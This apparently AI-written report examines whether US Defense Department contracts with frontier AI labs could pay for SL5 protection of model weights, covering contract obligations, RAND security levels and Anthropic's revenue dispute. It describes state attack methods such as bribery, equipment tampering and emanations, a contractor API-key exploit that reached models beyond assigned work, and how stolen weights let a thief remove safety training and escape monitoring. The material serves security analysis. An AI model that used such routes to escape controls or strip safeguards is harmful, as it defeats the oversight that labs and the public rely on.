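# US Defense Contracts with Frontier AI Companies and the Cost of Protecting Model Weights from State-Level Theft

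## Background: stolen model weights, security levels and how the government buys AI

In 2025 the US Defense Department gave four frontier labs agreements worth "up to" $200 million each. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. Its most valuable possession is its model weights, which are files that a foreign intelligence service would like to copy. Protecting them against the most capable states would cost a great deal, and some people have hoped that defense money could help pay for it. Comparing headline figures is not enough to test that hope, because the announced value of a contract can be many times what the company receives, and the price of a secure data center includes concrete, chips and electricity that the company would have bought anyway.

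### Model weights and what a thief gains

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training software runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. The weights are stored as very large tables. RAND (2024), the American research organization whose security scale most of this debate uses, expected a frontier model's weights to take up terabytes of storage.

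Model weights are worth stealing because they cost far more to produce than to use. A company starting from nothing needs computing power, data and considerable engineering skill. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, figures that have long since been surpassed. A thief who has the finished weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at the time at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words.

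*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's weights from the techniques and design know-how that went into them. The weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability" because the thief can run the model or adapt it with further training, without a research program. The know-how helps in building later models, but only for someone who also has the chips, data and engineers. A thief who takes only the weights therefore gets one model, which will become outdated as better ones appear, and does not get the lab's customers. These limits would matter a lot to a commercial rival, but less to a government that wants the capability for its own use.

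The thief also escapes the developer's control. In *Security*, a conference talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that whoever holds stolen weights can remove the safety training the developer added before release. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or cut off their access.

An incident at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows why that last power matters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model over the internet. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning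 about it in April 2026. Nobody had taken any weights, so closing the route ended the contractors' access. A lab cannot cut off access to stolen weights this way, because the thief runs them on other servers. By mid-2024 RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. The leaked models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

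### Why a state would want them

States have stolen expensive designs before. According to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, China obtained many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion. A country that steals aircraft plans still has to build the aircraft, but to use stolen model weights it needs only enough suitable chips, which it may already own.

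The larger motive concerns models that labs expect to have soon. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that when a lab is close to fully automating AI research, a model's economic value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from serving customers. A state that copied such a model would acquire a research workforce, and a state that feared a rival's model would have reason to interfere with it. Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields including energy, weapons development and AI. This forecast is weak evidence about the date, because a company has commercial reasons to describe its products as powerful, but it is better evidence of what a foreign intelligence service reads when it sets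 its priorities. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names well-resourced states among the attackers for whom weights are a valuable target.

There are already signs of foreign demand, but they do not prove that anyone has stolen weights. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese labs, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. The accusation came in a report on misuse of Claude, which is different from theft of its weights.

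One might object that Chinese labs have little left to steal if they have nearly caught up. Thiergart answered that closely matched rivals would have more reason to sabotage each other, and that other states with strong cyber forces would still want to attack. This is a fair argument for securing US labs in general, but the case for keeping weights secret still depends on those labs having a lead worth stealing.

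### The five security levels

RAND built its scale from interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier labs. The scale sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, then defines each security level by the class of attacker it should stop. The table summarizes the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them.

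| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with fewer means but real access |
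| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-sized operations a year, but they reserve SL5-sized operations for a handful of targets. An SL5-sized operation involves about 1,000 people whose expertise in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations is years ahead of anything public. They can also draw on state privileges such as legal cover and the interception of communications. They may bribe or blackmail an employee, get their own candidate hired, tamper with equipment before it arrives, or read the faint electronic signals that computers give off.

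The $1 billion is the attacker's budget, and the defense might cost less or far more. The figure may also understate the threat, because a state that already has a stock of undisclosed software flaws can mount another operation for much less than a newcomer would pay. For this reason, RAND warns against judging security by the cost of a single attack. RAND also listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories, and extra spending against one category does not make up for a gap in another. A lab with excellent software security can still lose its weights if an engineer takes a bribe. This makes SL5, the top tier of weight security, hard to buy one defense at a time.

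RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, a weaker claim than the "can likely thwart" of the lower levels. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together lab engineers, data center operators and government specialists, has since drafted a standard for it. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft, want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

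### Where the labs stand

Labs do not publish a rating on this scale, so their security levels are not known precisely. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force and deals with the companies directly, personally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, that the most advanced had perhaps begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts the labs at a level "broadly equivalent" to SL3. According to the essay, Anthropic has at least one SL4 measure, which lets only approved programs run, and has made partial progress on another, a limit on how fast data can leave the network. Both estimates are informal and neither rests on a published audit, but they agree with each other, and the year between them would account for the modest improvement.

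The same essay lists some ordinary mistakes by Anthropic. In March 2026 the company revealed Mythos Preview early by misconfiguring a publishing system, and later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Neither mistake exposed model weights, but patient attackers look for mistakes like these, and they make it hard to believe that the company's security as a whole was near the top of the scale.

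In its own account, updated on October 19, 2026, Anthropic says it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. SL5 designs rely on isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside world. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security practices, mostly to learn how much those practices would reduce productivity. The prototype did not have matching physical security. Anthropic also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 safety policy, reports that Anthropic has named SL4 in its recommendations for the industry as a whole.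 All of this suggests that labs are at about SL3, with parts of SL4 in place, and well short of SL5.

### How the government commits and pays money

Suppose the Defense Department signs a two-year other transaction agreement (OTA) with a fictional lab named Larkspur. An OTA is a kind of US government agreement, often used for prototypes, that is exempt from many ordinary contracting rules. The department announces that the agreement is worth "up to $100 million". That figure is the contract ceiling, the most the government may spend under the agreement, but the government does not promise to spend that much.

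On the day of signing, the department legally commits to pay $5 million for a first prototype. This commitment is called an obligation. Six months later, the department is satisfied with the work so far and obligates another $15 million, for a total of $20 million. Larkspur sends invoices as it completes parts of the work, and by the end of the first year the government has paid $12 million. These payments are called outlays. The other $8 million is still an obligation, which the government will pay as Larkspur finishes the work.

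In the second year the department adds a final $10 million and pays everything it still owes, and the agreement expires. Larkspur has received $30 million, an average of $15 million a year, under an agreement that the newspapers called a $100 million contract. The department did not spend the other $70 million, which it had never promised to spend. Larkspur's accounts may show slightly different figures for each year, because companies generally record revenue as they do the work and payment may come later. Larkspur could not have spent the whole $30 million on guards and shielded rooms, because it had to pay engineers and run chips to deliver what the department ordered.

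### The comparison to be made

This report compares net defense income with the added cost of security for one lab at a time. Net defense income is the money the lab receives from defense agreements, measured by outlays (or by obligations where the government has not published the payments), minus what the lab spends on delivering the work. The contract ceiling serves only as an upper limit. The incremental security cost of SL5 is what protection adds, in construction and running costs, to a facility or company that would exist anyway. Both cover the years from the 2025 awards to the end of 2029, the later end of the Task Force's target, with recurring costs given as annual figures and one-time costs as lump sums. The questions are whether the defense money covers the added cost of SL5 over those years and, if it falls short, whether the shortfall is what keeps the labs from reaching SL5.

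## What the 2025 awards of up to $200 million actually committed

When the Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in June and July 2025, it committed $1,999,998 to each. That is about 1 percent of the $200 million maximum, and the four commitments total just under $8 million. The department has since expanded the work, and it may have paid the companies in ways that are hard for outsiders to see. But public evidence shows only about $2 million committed under each of these four agreements.

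### Four nearly identical awards

OpenAI's agreement came first, in June 2025. The Department of Defense announced the others on July 14 in almost the same words. Each was a "fixed amount" prototype OTA, meaning the department pays a set price for agreed work, whatever it costs the company. The companies would develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise" uses, roughly combat and office work, and would do most of the work in the Washington area. The money committed at signing came from the 2025 budget for research, development, test and evaluation.

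The department's notices gave $200,000,000 as the "value" of each agreement and mentioned the $1,999,998 only three sentences later, which probably explains why the larger figure became better known. The companies were more careful, at least in the body of their announcements. Anthropic and OpenAI both called the $200 million a ceiling, as did Kelly (2025) in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, though that title omits the word. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) also has "up to" in the article but not in the headline.

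The notice for the fourth award names AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco rather than xAI, but the award is almost certainly xAI's. xAI announced its agreement for the same amount on the day of the notice, and the four agreement numbers run consecutively. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on the contract paperwork, also lists xAI as the fourth company.

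The table combines the department's announcements with entries from HigherGov, a commercial website that republishes federal procurement records.

| Company | Agreement number | Ceiling | Obligated at award | Dates | Latest recorded total obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | June 16, 2025 to June 15, 2027 | About $2.0 million (entry modified March 31, 2026) |
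| Google | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027 | About $2.0 million (entry modified August 15, 2025) |
| Anthropic | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027 | About $2.0 million (entry modified August 15, 2025) |
| xAI, as AIQ Phase LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | July 2025, for two years | $1,999,998 (as of October 2025) |

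The figures for Google, Anthropic and AIQ Phase are as of October 2025. They are good evidence about the original awards but weak evidence about 2026, when the department renegotiated its dealings with the labs.

The $1,999,998 committed to each of the four companies looks like a standard opening sum, enough to start work while the department decided how much more it wanted. The companies sell different products at different prices, so four separately priced prototypes would be very unlikely to come to the same figure.

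### OpenAI's entry in 2026

OpenAI's entry is the most useful of the four because officials were still changing it nine months into the agreement. According to HigherGov, by March 31, 2026 they had extended the end date from June 15, 2026 to June 15, 2027 and raised the potential value from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999. HigherGov gives no reason for the increase. The total obligated was still about $2.0 million.

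The database lists OpenAI's agreement with a potential value of $1,999,999, although the announced ceiling was $200 million. The department could have cut the ceiling, but officials more likely entered only the funded amount in that field. Google's and Anthropic's entries had the same low figure by August 15, 2025, a month after the department had announced $200 million for each company, and The Intercept still described all four agreements as worth up to $200 million in September 2026. HigherGov labels OpenAI's agreement "100% Funded" because it measures the money committed against the $1,999,999 in the database, but that money was 1 percent of the announced ceiling.

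The later end date is not a sign of new money either. Google's and Anthropic's entries already had two-year terms in August 2025, so the change may have put OpenAI on the same schedule, though it also gives the department longer to spend. HigherGov showed OpenAI's term as half over, which dates that snapshot to about mid-June 2026. To reach the ceiling by the end of the term, the department would have had to commit around $16.5 million a month for a year, after committing about $2 million in the entire first year.

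OpenAI's work expanded twice in February 2026, but the total obligated showed no visible change in the March 31 update. On February 6, OpenAI and the department signed an expanded version of the contract, numbered P00003, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). On February 27, they signed another version, which let the armed forces use OpenAI's services on classified networks.

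This could be because the department paid for the new work through a separate or classified order, or because officials have not yet entered the change. OpenAI may also have taken on the work without extra pay, in the hope of bigger orders later. That would be unusual for most contractors, but OpenAI has given government customers large discounts. In September, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. Under the agreement, federal, state, local and tribal governments pay no license fee, which is normally $15 per user per month, and get half off the price of usage. An expansion of the military's use of AI therefore may not bring a matching payment.

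The prototype agreements could also lead to larger ones. If the department held a competition for a prototype and the prototype succeeds, US law lets it award a follow-on production agreement without a new competition. HigherGov lists all four awards as competed. The prospect of a production agreement may have been worth more to the labs than the first $2 million. Such an agreement could have its own number and funding, in which case the money would not appear in the entries for the 2025 awards.

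### What the companies agreed to deliver

The best account of what the government was buying comes from more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained in 2026 through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has posted the documents online. They include the original agreements and later amendments, but the government blacked out much of the text.

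The companies' main task was to build prototype AI tools to help the armed forces fight, make decisions, gather intelligence and manage supplies. All four companies agreed to provide access to their best language models and to refine them for problems such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This work requires spending on engineers and computing power.

The companies also agreed to comment on the department's AI strategy, brief officials on their models' performance and the direction of the technology, and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. They would run sessions to forecast the risks of upcoming models so that new capabilities did not surprise the department. Google agreed to lead seminars on responsible use of AI and to brief the department on how adversaries use the technology. A commitment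 of $2 million would cover little of this work. It makes sense as payment for the first stage, or as a subsidy to companies that expected to earn their return elsewhere.

The department later added deliverables to the agreements, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Most of what is public about the later work comes from OpenAI's amendments, and part of that is disputed. The released text of amendment P00003 called for the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI told The Intercept that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the signed agreement did not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew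 the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that it was not the final text.

The heading above the disputed passage matters more for estimating costs than the argument over refusals. The same heading appears in the February 27 version, with all the text beneath it blacked out. OpenAI therefore seems to have agreed to some kind of custom model work, whatever the final wording about refusals. The February 27 version also provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations around the world), and help staff install and use the system. Custom models and field engineers are expensive to supply, so any money the department added for this work would have come with large new costs.

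The Intercept reports no payment schedule and no term that requires the companies to protect their model weights. Either could be behind the redactions, so this is only weak evidence that the agreements lack them. The closest thing to a security benefit is a provision in all four agreements that allows the department to give the labs test datasets, plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military missions and threats. A lab might learn something useful about foreign intelligence services this way, and RAND expected that reaching SL5 would take help from the national security community. But the stated purpose of the briefings is to guide the development and release of the companies' technology and its application to military problems, not to help the labs protect their weights.

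### What public records can miss

A search for the four agreement numbers would miss other agreements with the same companies. HigherGov lists one between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, for "AI platform training". It runs from October 16, 2025 to October 15, 2026 and is worth up to $3.5 million, all of which Cyber Command had obligated by the day the agreement began. Recorded obligations under the two OpenAI agreements total about $5.5 million, nearly two-thirds of it from the Cyber Command agreement. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, described that agreement as the company's largest public payout from the federal government and found only one earlier discussion of it by a person, a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis company.

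Part of the reason is that OTAs, including the 2025 agreements, are hard to find. Poulson explains that they do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending website, because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary contracts. The older contract database did list them, but in late February 2026 it began redirecting visitors to another site that requires an account to see the records.

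Some contracts also disappear from the record after publication. Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Defense Department had deleted the public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, citing national security exceptions in the procurement rules. The largest was a $142 million contract with ECS Federal, a staffing company, to analyze drone and satellite surveillance. None of the deleted contracts that Poulson names belonged to a frontier lab, but the deletions show that the department can keep AI contracts of this size out of public view. A large order could therefore exist without appearing in the database, especially for work on classified networks. Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the department signed agreements for such work with seven companies on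 May 1, 2026.

Resellers also complicate the count. Government agencies often buy software through an intermediary, and Carahsoft, one of the largest, publishes a purchase guide for agencies that want ChatGPT. These sales can appear in the records under Carahsoft's name, so a search for OpenAI would miss them. The recorded amount may also include the reseller's share. Google is also one of the vendors on the department's main cloud-computing contract, through which it can sell AI services alongside storage and computing.

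OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February that ChatGPT would join other labs' models on GenAI.mil, the military's own platform for AI tools, which 3 million civilian and military personnel use. OpenAI presented this as a new phase that built on its 2025 pilot, but the announcement is not evidence that the department would pay for it under the 2025 agreement. The number of users is also a poor guide to revenue, because OpenAI offers free government licenses.

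The databases can also include awards that were never made. Poulson reported that a security researcher had entered two fictitious $1 subcontracts to OpenAI in official databases to show that it was possible. Several years earlier, Poulson had found a fake entry in which the software company Palantir appeared to have awarded itself $1 billion. OpenAI's genuine entry lists the work in Las Vegas, while the department's announcement put most of it around Washington. The $1,999,998 figure is more trustworthy than one found only in a database because it also appears in the department's own announcements, but the later totals do not appear there.

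The department has therefore committed at least about $2 million per lab under the 2025 agreements, though the true total is uncertain. Hidden orders could have raised it, but they would have to be about a hundred times larger than the visible ones to bring it to $200 million per lab, so $200 million is not a sensible estimate.

### How far ceilings predict spending elsewhere

Federal contracts commonly have ceilings well above actual spending, particularly when the government signs one broad agreement and then places orders under it. The Defense Department signed such an agreement for cloud computing, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. Its combined ceiling is $9 billion. The companies compete for individual orders, and the department commits money as it places them. A company that wins few orders gets little money, so dividing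 the $9 billion by four would not show what any one company earns.

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution study by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), covers contracts across the federal government that mention AI in their descriptions. It compares the money obligated under those contracts with their potential value, the most they could be worth. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the two.

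| Brookings count | Contracts that took effect | Obligated | Potential value | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

The 2026 count covers 1,743 contracts. The Defense Department accounts for almost 99 percent of their potential value, so the count largely reflects how that department buys AI. Between the 2024 and 2026 counts, obligations grew about elevenfold while potential value grew twentyfold.

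In the earliest count, most of the vendors were small firms. Larger companies and multiyear contracts followed, and by 2026 most of the potential value was in contracts that set the price separately for each order. An agency risks little by giving such a contract a high ceiling, because it commits to nothing until it places an order. A high ceiling also lets the agency avoid negotiating a new contract if demand is strong. The growth in ceilings is therefore better evidence that the department wants to keep its options open than that it plans to spend the money.

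The 8 percent figure will probably rise, because some of these contracts were only weeks old in March 2026 and agencies add money over the life of a contract. A few very large contracts could also account for much of the gap, in which case the average would be a poor guide to a typical agreement. Most of the vendors are not frontier labs. Denford and colleagues name Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and Accenture Federal Services among the larger firms that had entered the market by 2024.

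The four 2025 agreements may not contribute to the gap in the Brookings figures. The Brookings search could have picked up OpenAI's agreement, since the entry's description mentions AI. But if the data listed the same potential value as HigherGov, the agreement would count as a fully committed $2 million contract, and the other $198 million would not appear. Other contracts whose announced ceilings never reached the database would have the same effect, and the real gap between announcements and commitments would be wider than the Brookings figures suggest.

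The Brookings shares give a rough estimate of the commitments a lab might receive under a $200 million ceiling. The 2026 share implies about $16 million, eight times the amount in OpenAI's entry. The 2024 share implies $29 million, and the 2022 share, which comes from a market of small contracts unlike this one, implies $147 million. This range is so wide that the ceiling is nearly useless as a forecast. The $16 million figure is still reasonable to test alongside the recorded $2 million, because it comes from the same department in the same years and allows for some spending that did not yet appear in OpenAI's entry.

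## How much the labs earn from defense work in all

The 2025 agreements account for only part of what frontier labs earn from the US military. Public records show about $2 million committed to Anthropic under its agreement. In March 2026, an Anthropic executive swore that the company expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers that year. Some of that would have come from civilian agencies, and some from sales Anthropic had not yet made. Much of the rest probably came through other companies that sell to the military.

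### Sales through other companies

To sell directly for classified work, a lab needs a security clearance and an approved place to run its models, and these take a long time to get. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided most of the company's lawsuit against the government.

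Cloud providers and defense software companies often already have their approvals, so a lab can reach the military sooner by supplying those companies. Business Wire's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* announced in November 2024 that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. In April 2025, Anthropic added a route through Google's cloud using Palantir's FedStart program, according to Business Wire's *Anthropic Joins Palantir’s FedStart Program to Deploy Claude Application*. The Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partner platforms since March 2025, four months before it signed its own agreement with Anthropic.

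When a military analyst uses Claude through Palantir, the government pays Palantir under Palantir's contract, and Palantir pays for the model out of its own revenue. As with sales through resellers, neither payment appears under the lab's name. Hornstein, a reporter at The Information, noted that about 42 percent of Palantir's nearly $4.5 billion in 2025 revenue, or about $1.9 billion, came from US government contracts. If Palantir had passed 5 percent of that to Anthropic, the lab would have received about $95 million for the year, more than 40 times its recorded obligation. The 5 percent is hypothetical, but even a small share of Palantir's government revenue could be worth more than the direct agreement.

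Defense contractors also buy Claude. Some build it into products they sell to the government, and others use it to write software or documents that the government pays for. How much of this counts as defense revenue is debatable, because a programmer at an aerospace company might use the same subscription to work on both fighter jets and airliners.

### What Anthropic's executives swore

The best public evidence on the total comes from a dispute over how the military could use Claude. The Defense Department wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for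 suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Anthropic sued on March 9. To show the court how much the government was harming the company, three executives gave sworn statements about its revenue. Reuters summarized the statements in a list carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The figures cover different groups of customers, so adding them together would be a mistake.

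| Sworn figure | Executive | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $150 million | Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector | Annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts, which Anthropic expected to lose immediately |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars | Krishna Rao, chief financial officer | 2026 revenue at risk from work for the Defense Department alone |
| More than $500 million | Ramasamy | Annual recurring revenue expected in 2026 from the whole public sector |
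| Multiple billions of dollars | Rao | Possible loss of 2026 revenue across all customers, most of them commercial |

Annual recurring revenue is what customers would pay over a year if they kept paying at their current rate. A customer who starts paying $1 million a month in December adds $12 million to this figure but pays only $1 million that year. A company that expected to reach $500 million during 2026 could therefore have expected to receive much less that year. The $150 million is presumably part of the $500 million, since the Defense Department is a public-sector customer.

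Rao's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars comes closest to total defense revenue because it includes sales to contractors as well as to the department itself. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes the declaration at length. Rao's team estimated the losses under several assumptions about how customers would interpret the government's actions. The figure is the revenue at risk under the narrowest interpretation, in which customers would stop using Claude only in their work for the department.

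On the broadest interpretation, customers would fear losing their government contracts if they dealt with Anthropic at all. Rao thought this could cut revenue from defense contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent. The "multiple billions" came from applying the estimates to Anthropic's whole business and adjusting for how likely each kind of customer was to take the broadest view, so the total includes customers with no military work. Some of the losses were outside defense. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said that a financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract and that negotiations with financial institutions, worth about $180 million combined, had been disrupted.

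BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reports that court documents put the possible cost at $5 billion. This may be a misreading, because the $5 billion in Rao's declaration is all the revenue Anthropic had earned since it began selling its products.

The sworn figures are probably on the high side, because Anthropic needed to show serious harm and much of what it described was expected future income. Its recurring public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, so the forecast for the year depended heavily on whether that growth would continue. Smith said, for example, that a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic counted this as a loss of more than $100 million in anticipated revenue.

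But the executives were under oath, and the department knew what it was paying under its own contracts and could have challenged a badly inflated figure. There is also separate evidence of heavy use. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive described Claude as "extensively deployed" across the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, for work including intelligence analysis and operational planning. It is therefore believable that Anthropic expected hundreds of millions of dollars for 2026, although it may have been receiving much less when the dispute began.

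### The ruling and what followed

On August 27, 2026, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements, and that the supply chain designation broke the law Hegseth had relied on. But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a different law, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation 2–1, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to do so, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

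Even a complete victory in court would not bring the sales back, because the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. By June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to a department statement reported by Fortune (2026). The remaining work may not have paid much either, so continued military use of Claude is poor evidence of continued revenue. Anthropic had offered to keep supplying its models at "nominal cost" during the transition. It also gave government partners access to Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities, and committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers.

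Anthropic's defense revenue in late 2026 is probably far below what the company expected in March. The sworn figures are now a better guide to what a lab can earn while the department favors it than to Anthropic's current revenue. They also show how quickly a lab can lose that income. A lab that had signed a ten-year lease on a secure building because of its defense sales would still owe rent after losing them.

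### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's decision. The department had already announced in December 2025 that it would deploy Google's Gemini models (Fortune, 2026).

On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX. SpaceX had merged with xAI earlier in the year, so the list includes three of the four labs with 2025 agreements, all but Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the agreements cover systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's categories for systems that can hold classified information. The companies' products would be available through GenAI.mil.

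SiliconANGLE gives no dollar value for any of the agreements and says it is unclear which products they cover. Nvidia, for example, sells chips but also releases language models. Reflection AI had not announced a commercial product, which suggests that at least some of the agreements allowed companies to compete for later orders but bought little at signing. A combined value would reveal little about what the labs earn, because Amazon and Microsoft could receive a large share of it for providing the computers that run other companies' models.

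The number of users gives a rough idea of how much money might be involved. By May, more than 1.3 million department personnel had adopted GenAI.mil. The 3 million in OpenAI's February announcement probably includes everyone with access. At OpenAI's normal government license fee of $15 a month, licenses for 1.3 million users would cost the department about $234 million a year, divided among several suppliers. Because OpenAI waives that fee, large revenue would have to come from heavy usage, such as AI agents running for hours, or from custom models and the engineers who support them.

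The work Anthropic lost may also be worth less to OpenAI, Google and xAI individually than it was to Anthropic. The department said in June that it would no longer depend on a single AI provider. If it split Anthropic's expected $150 million equally among the three, each would get $50 million a year. Total spending could grow enough to offset this, but the suppliers would also compete on price.

### Defense revenue beside total revenue

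In March 2026, when the executives made their statements, Anthropic's total revenue was running at about $19 billion a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud*. The $150 million in Defense Department contracts equaled 0.8 percent of that, and the $500 million expected from the whole public sector equaled 2.6 percent.

The rest of the business then grew so fast that these shares were soon out of date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes its total from the company's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. $150 million is about 0.2 percent of that total, and $500 million is about 0.6 percent. Anthropic's actual defense share in October was probably even smaller, because the department had spent most of the year moving to other suppliers.

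A run rate scales a short period's revenue up to a full year, so revenue already earned is a useful check on it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, and the 45 percent growth rate implies about $11.6 billion for the second. That makes roughly $33 billion in nine months, and about $50 billion for the year if the fourth quarter only matches the third. Even if Rao's "hundreds of millions" meant $900 million, and Anthropic had kept all of it, defense work would have supplied less than 2 percent of the company's 2026 revenue.

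According to Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, no customer supplied more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This rules out very heavy dependence on the Defense Department or on one reseller, but 10 percent of $33 billion is $3.3 billion, so this limit does little to narrow the estimate of defense revenue.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026. The roughly $5.5 million in recorded obligations under its two known defense agreements is about 0.01 percent of that. If OpenAI had taken over all the Defense Department work that Anthropic expected to lose immediately, the share would be 0.3 percent.

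Similar percentages for Google and xAI would be misleading. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and SpaceX sells rocket launches to the military, so neither company's total revenue is a good measure of the size of its AI business.

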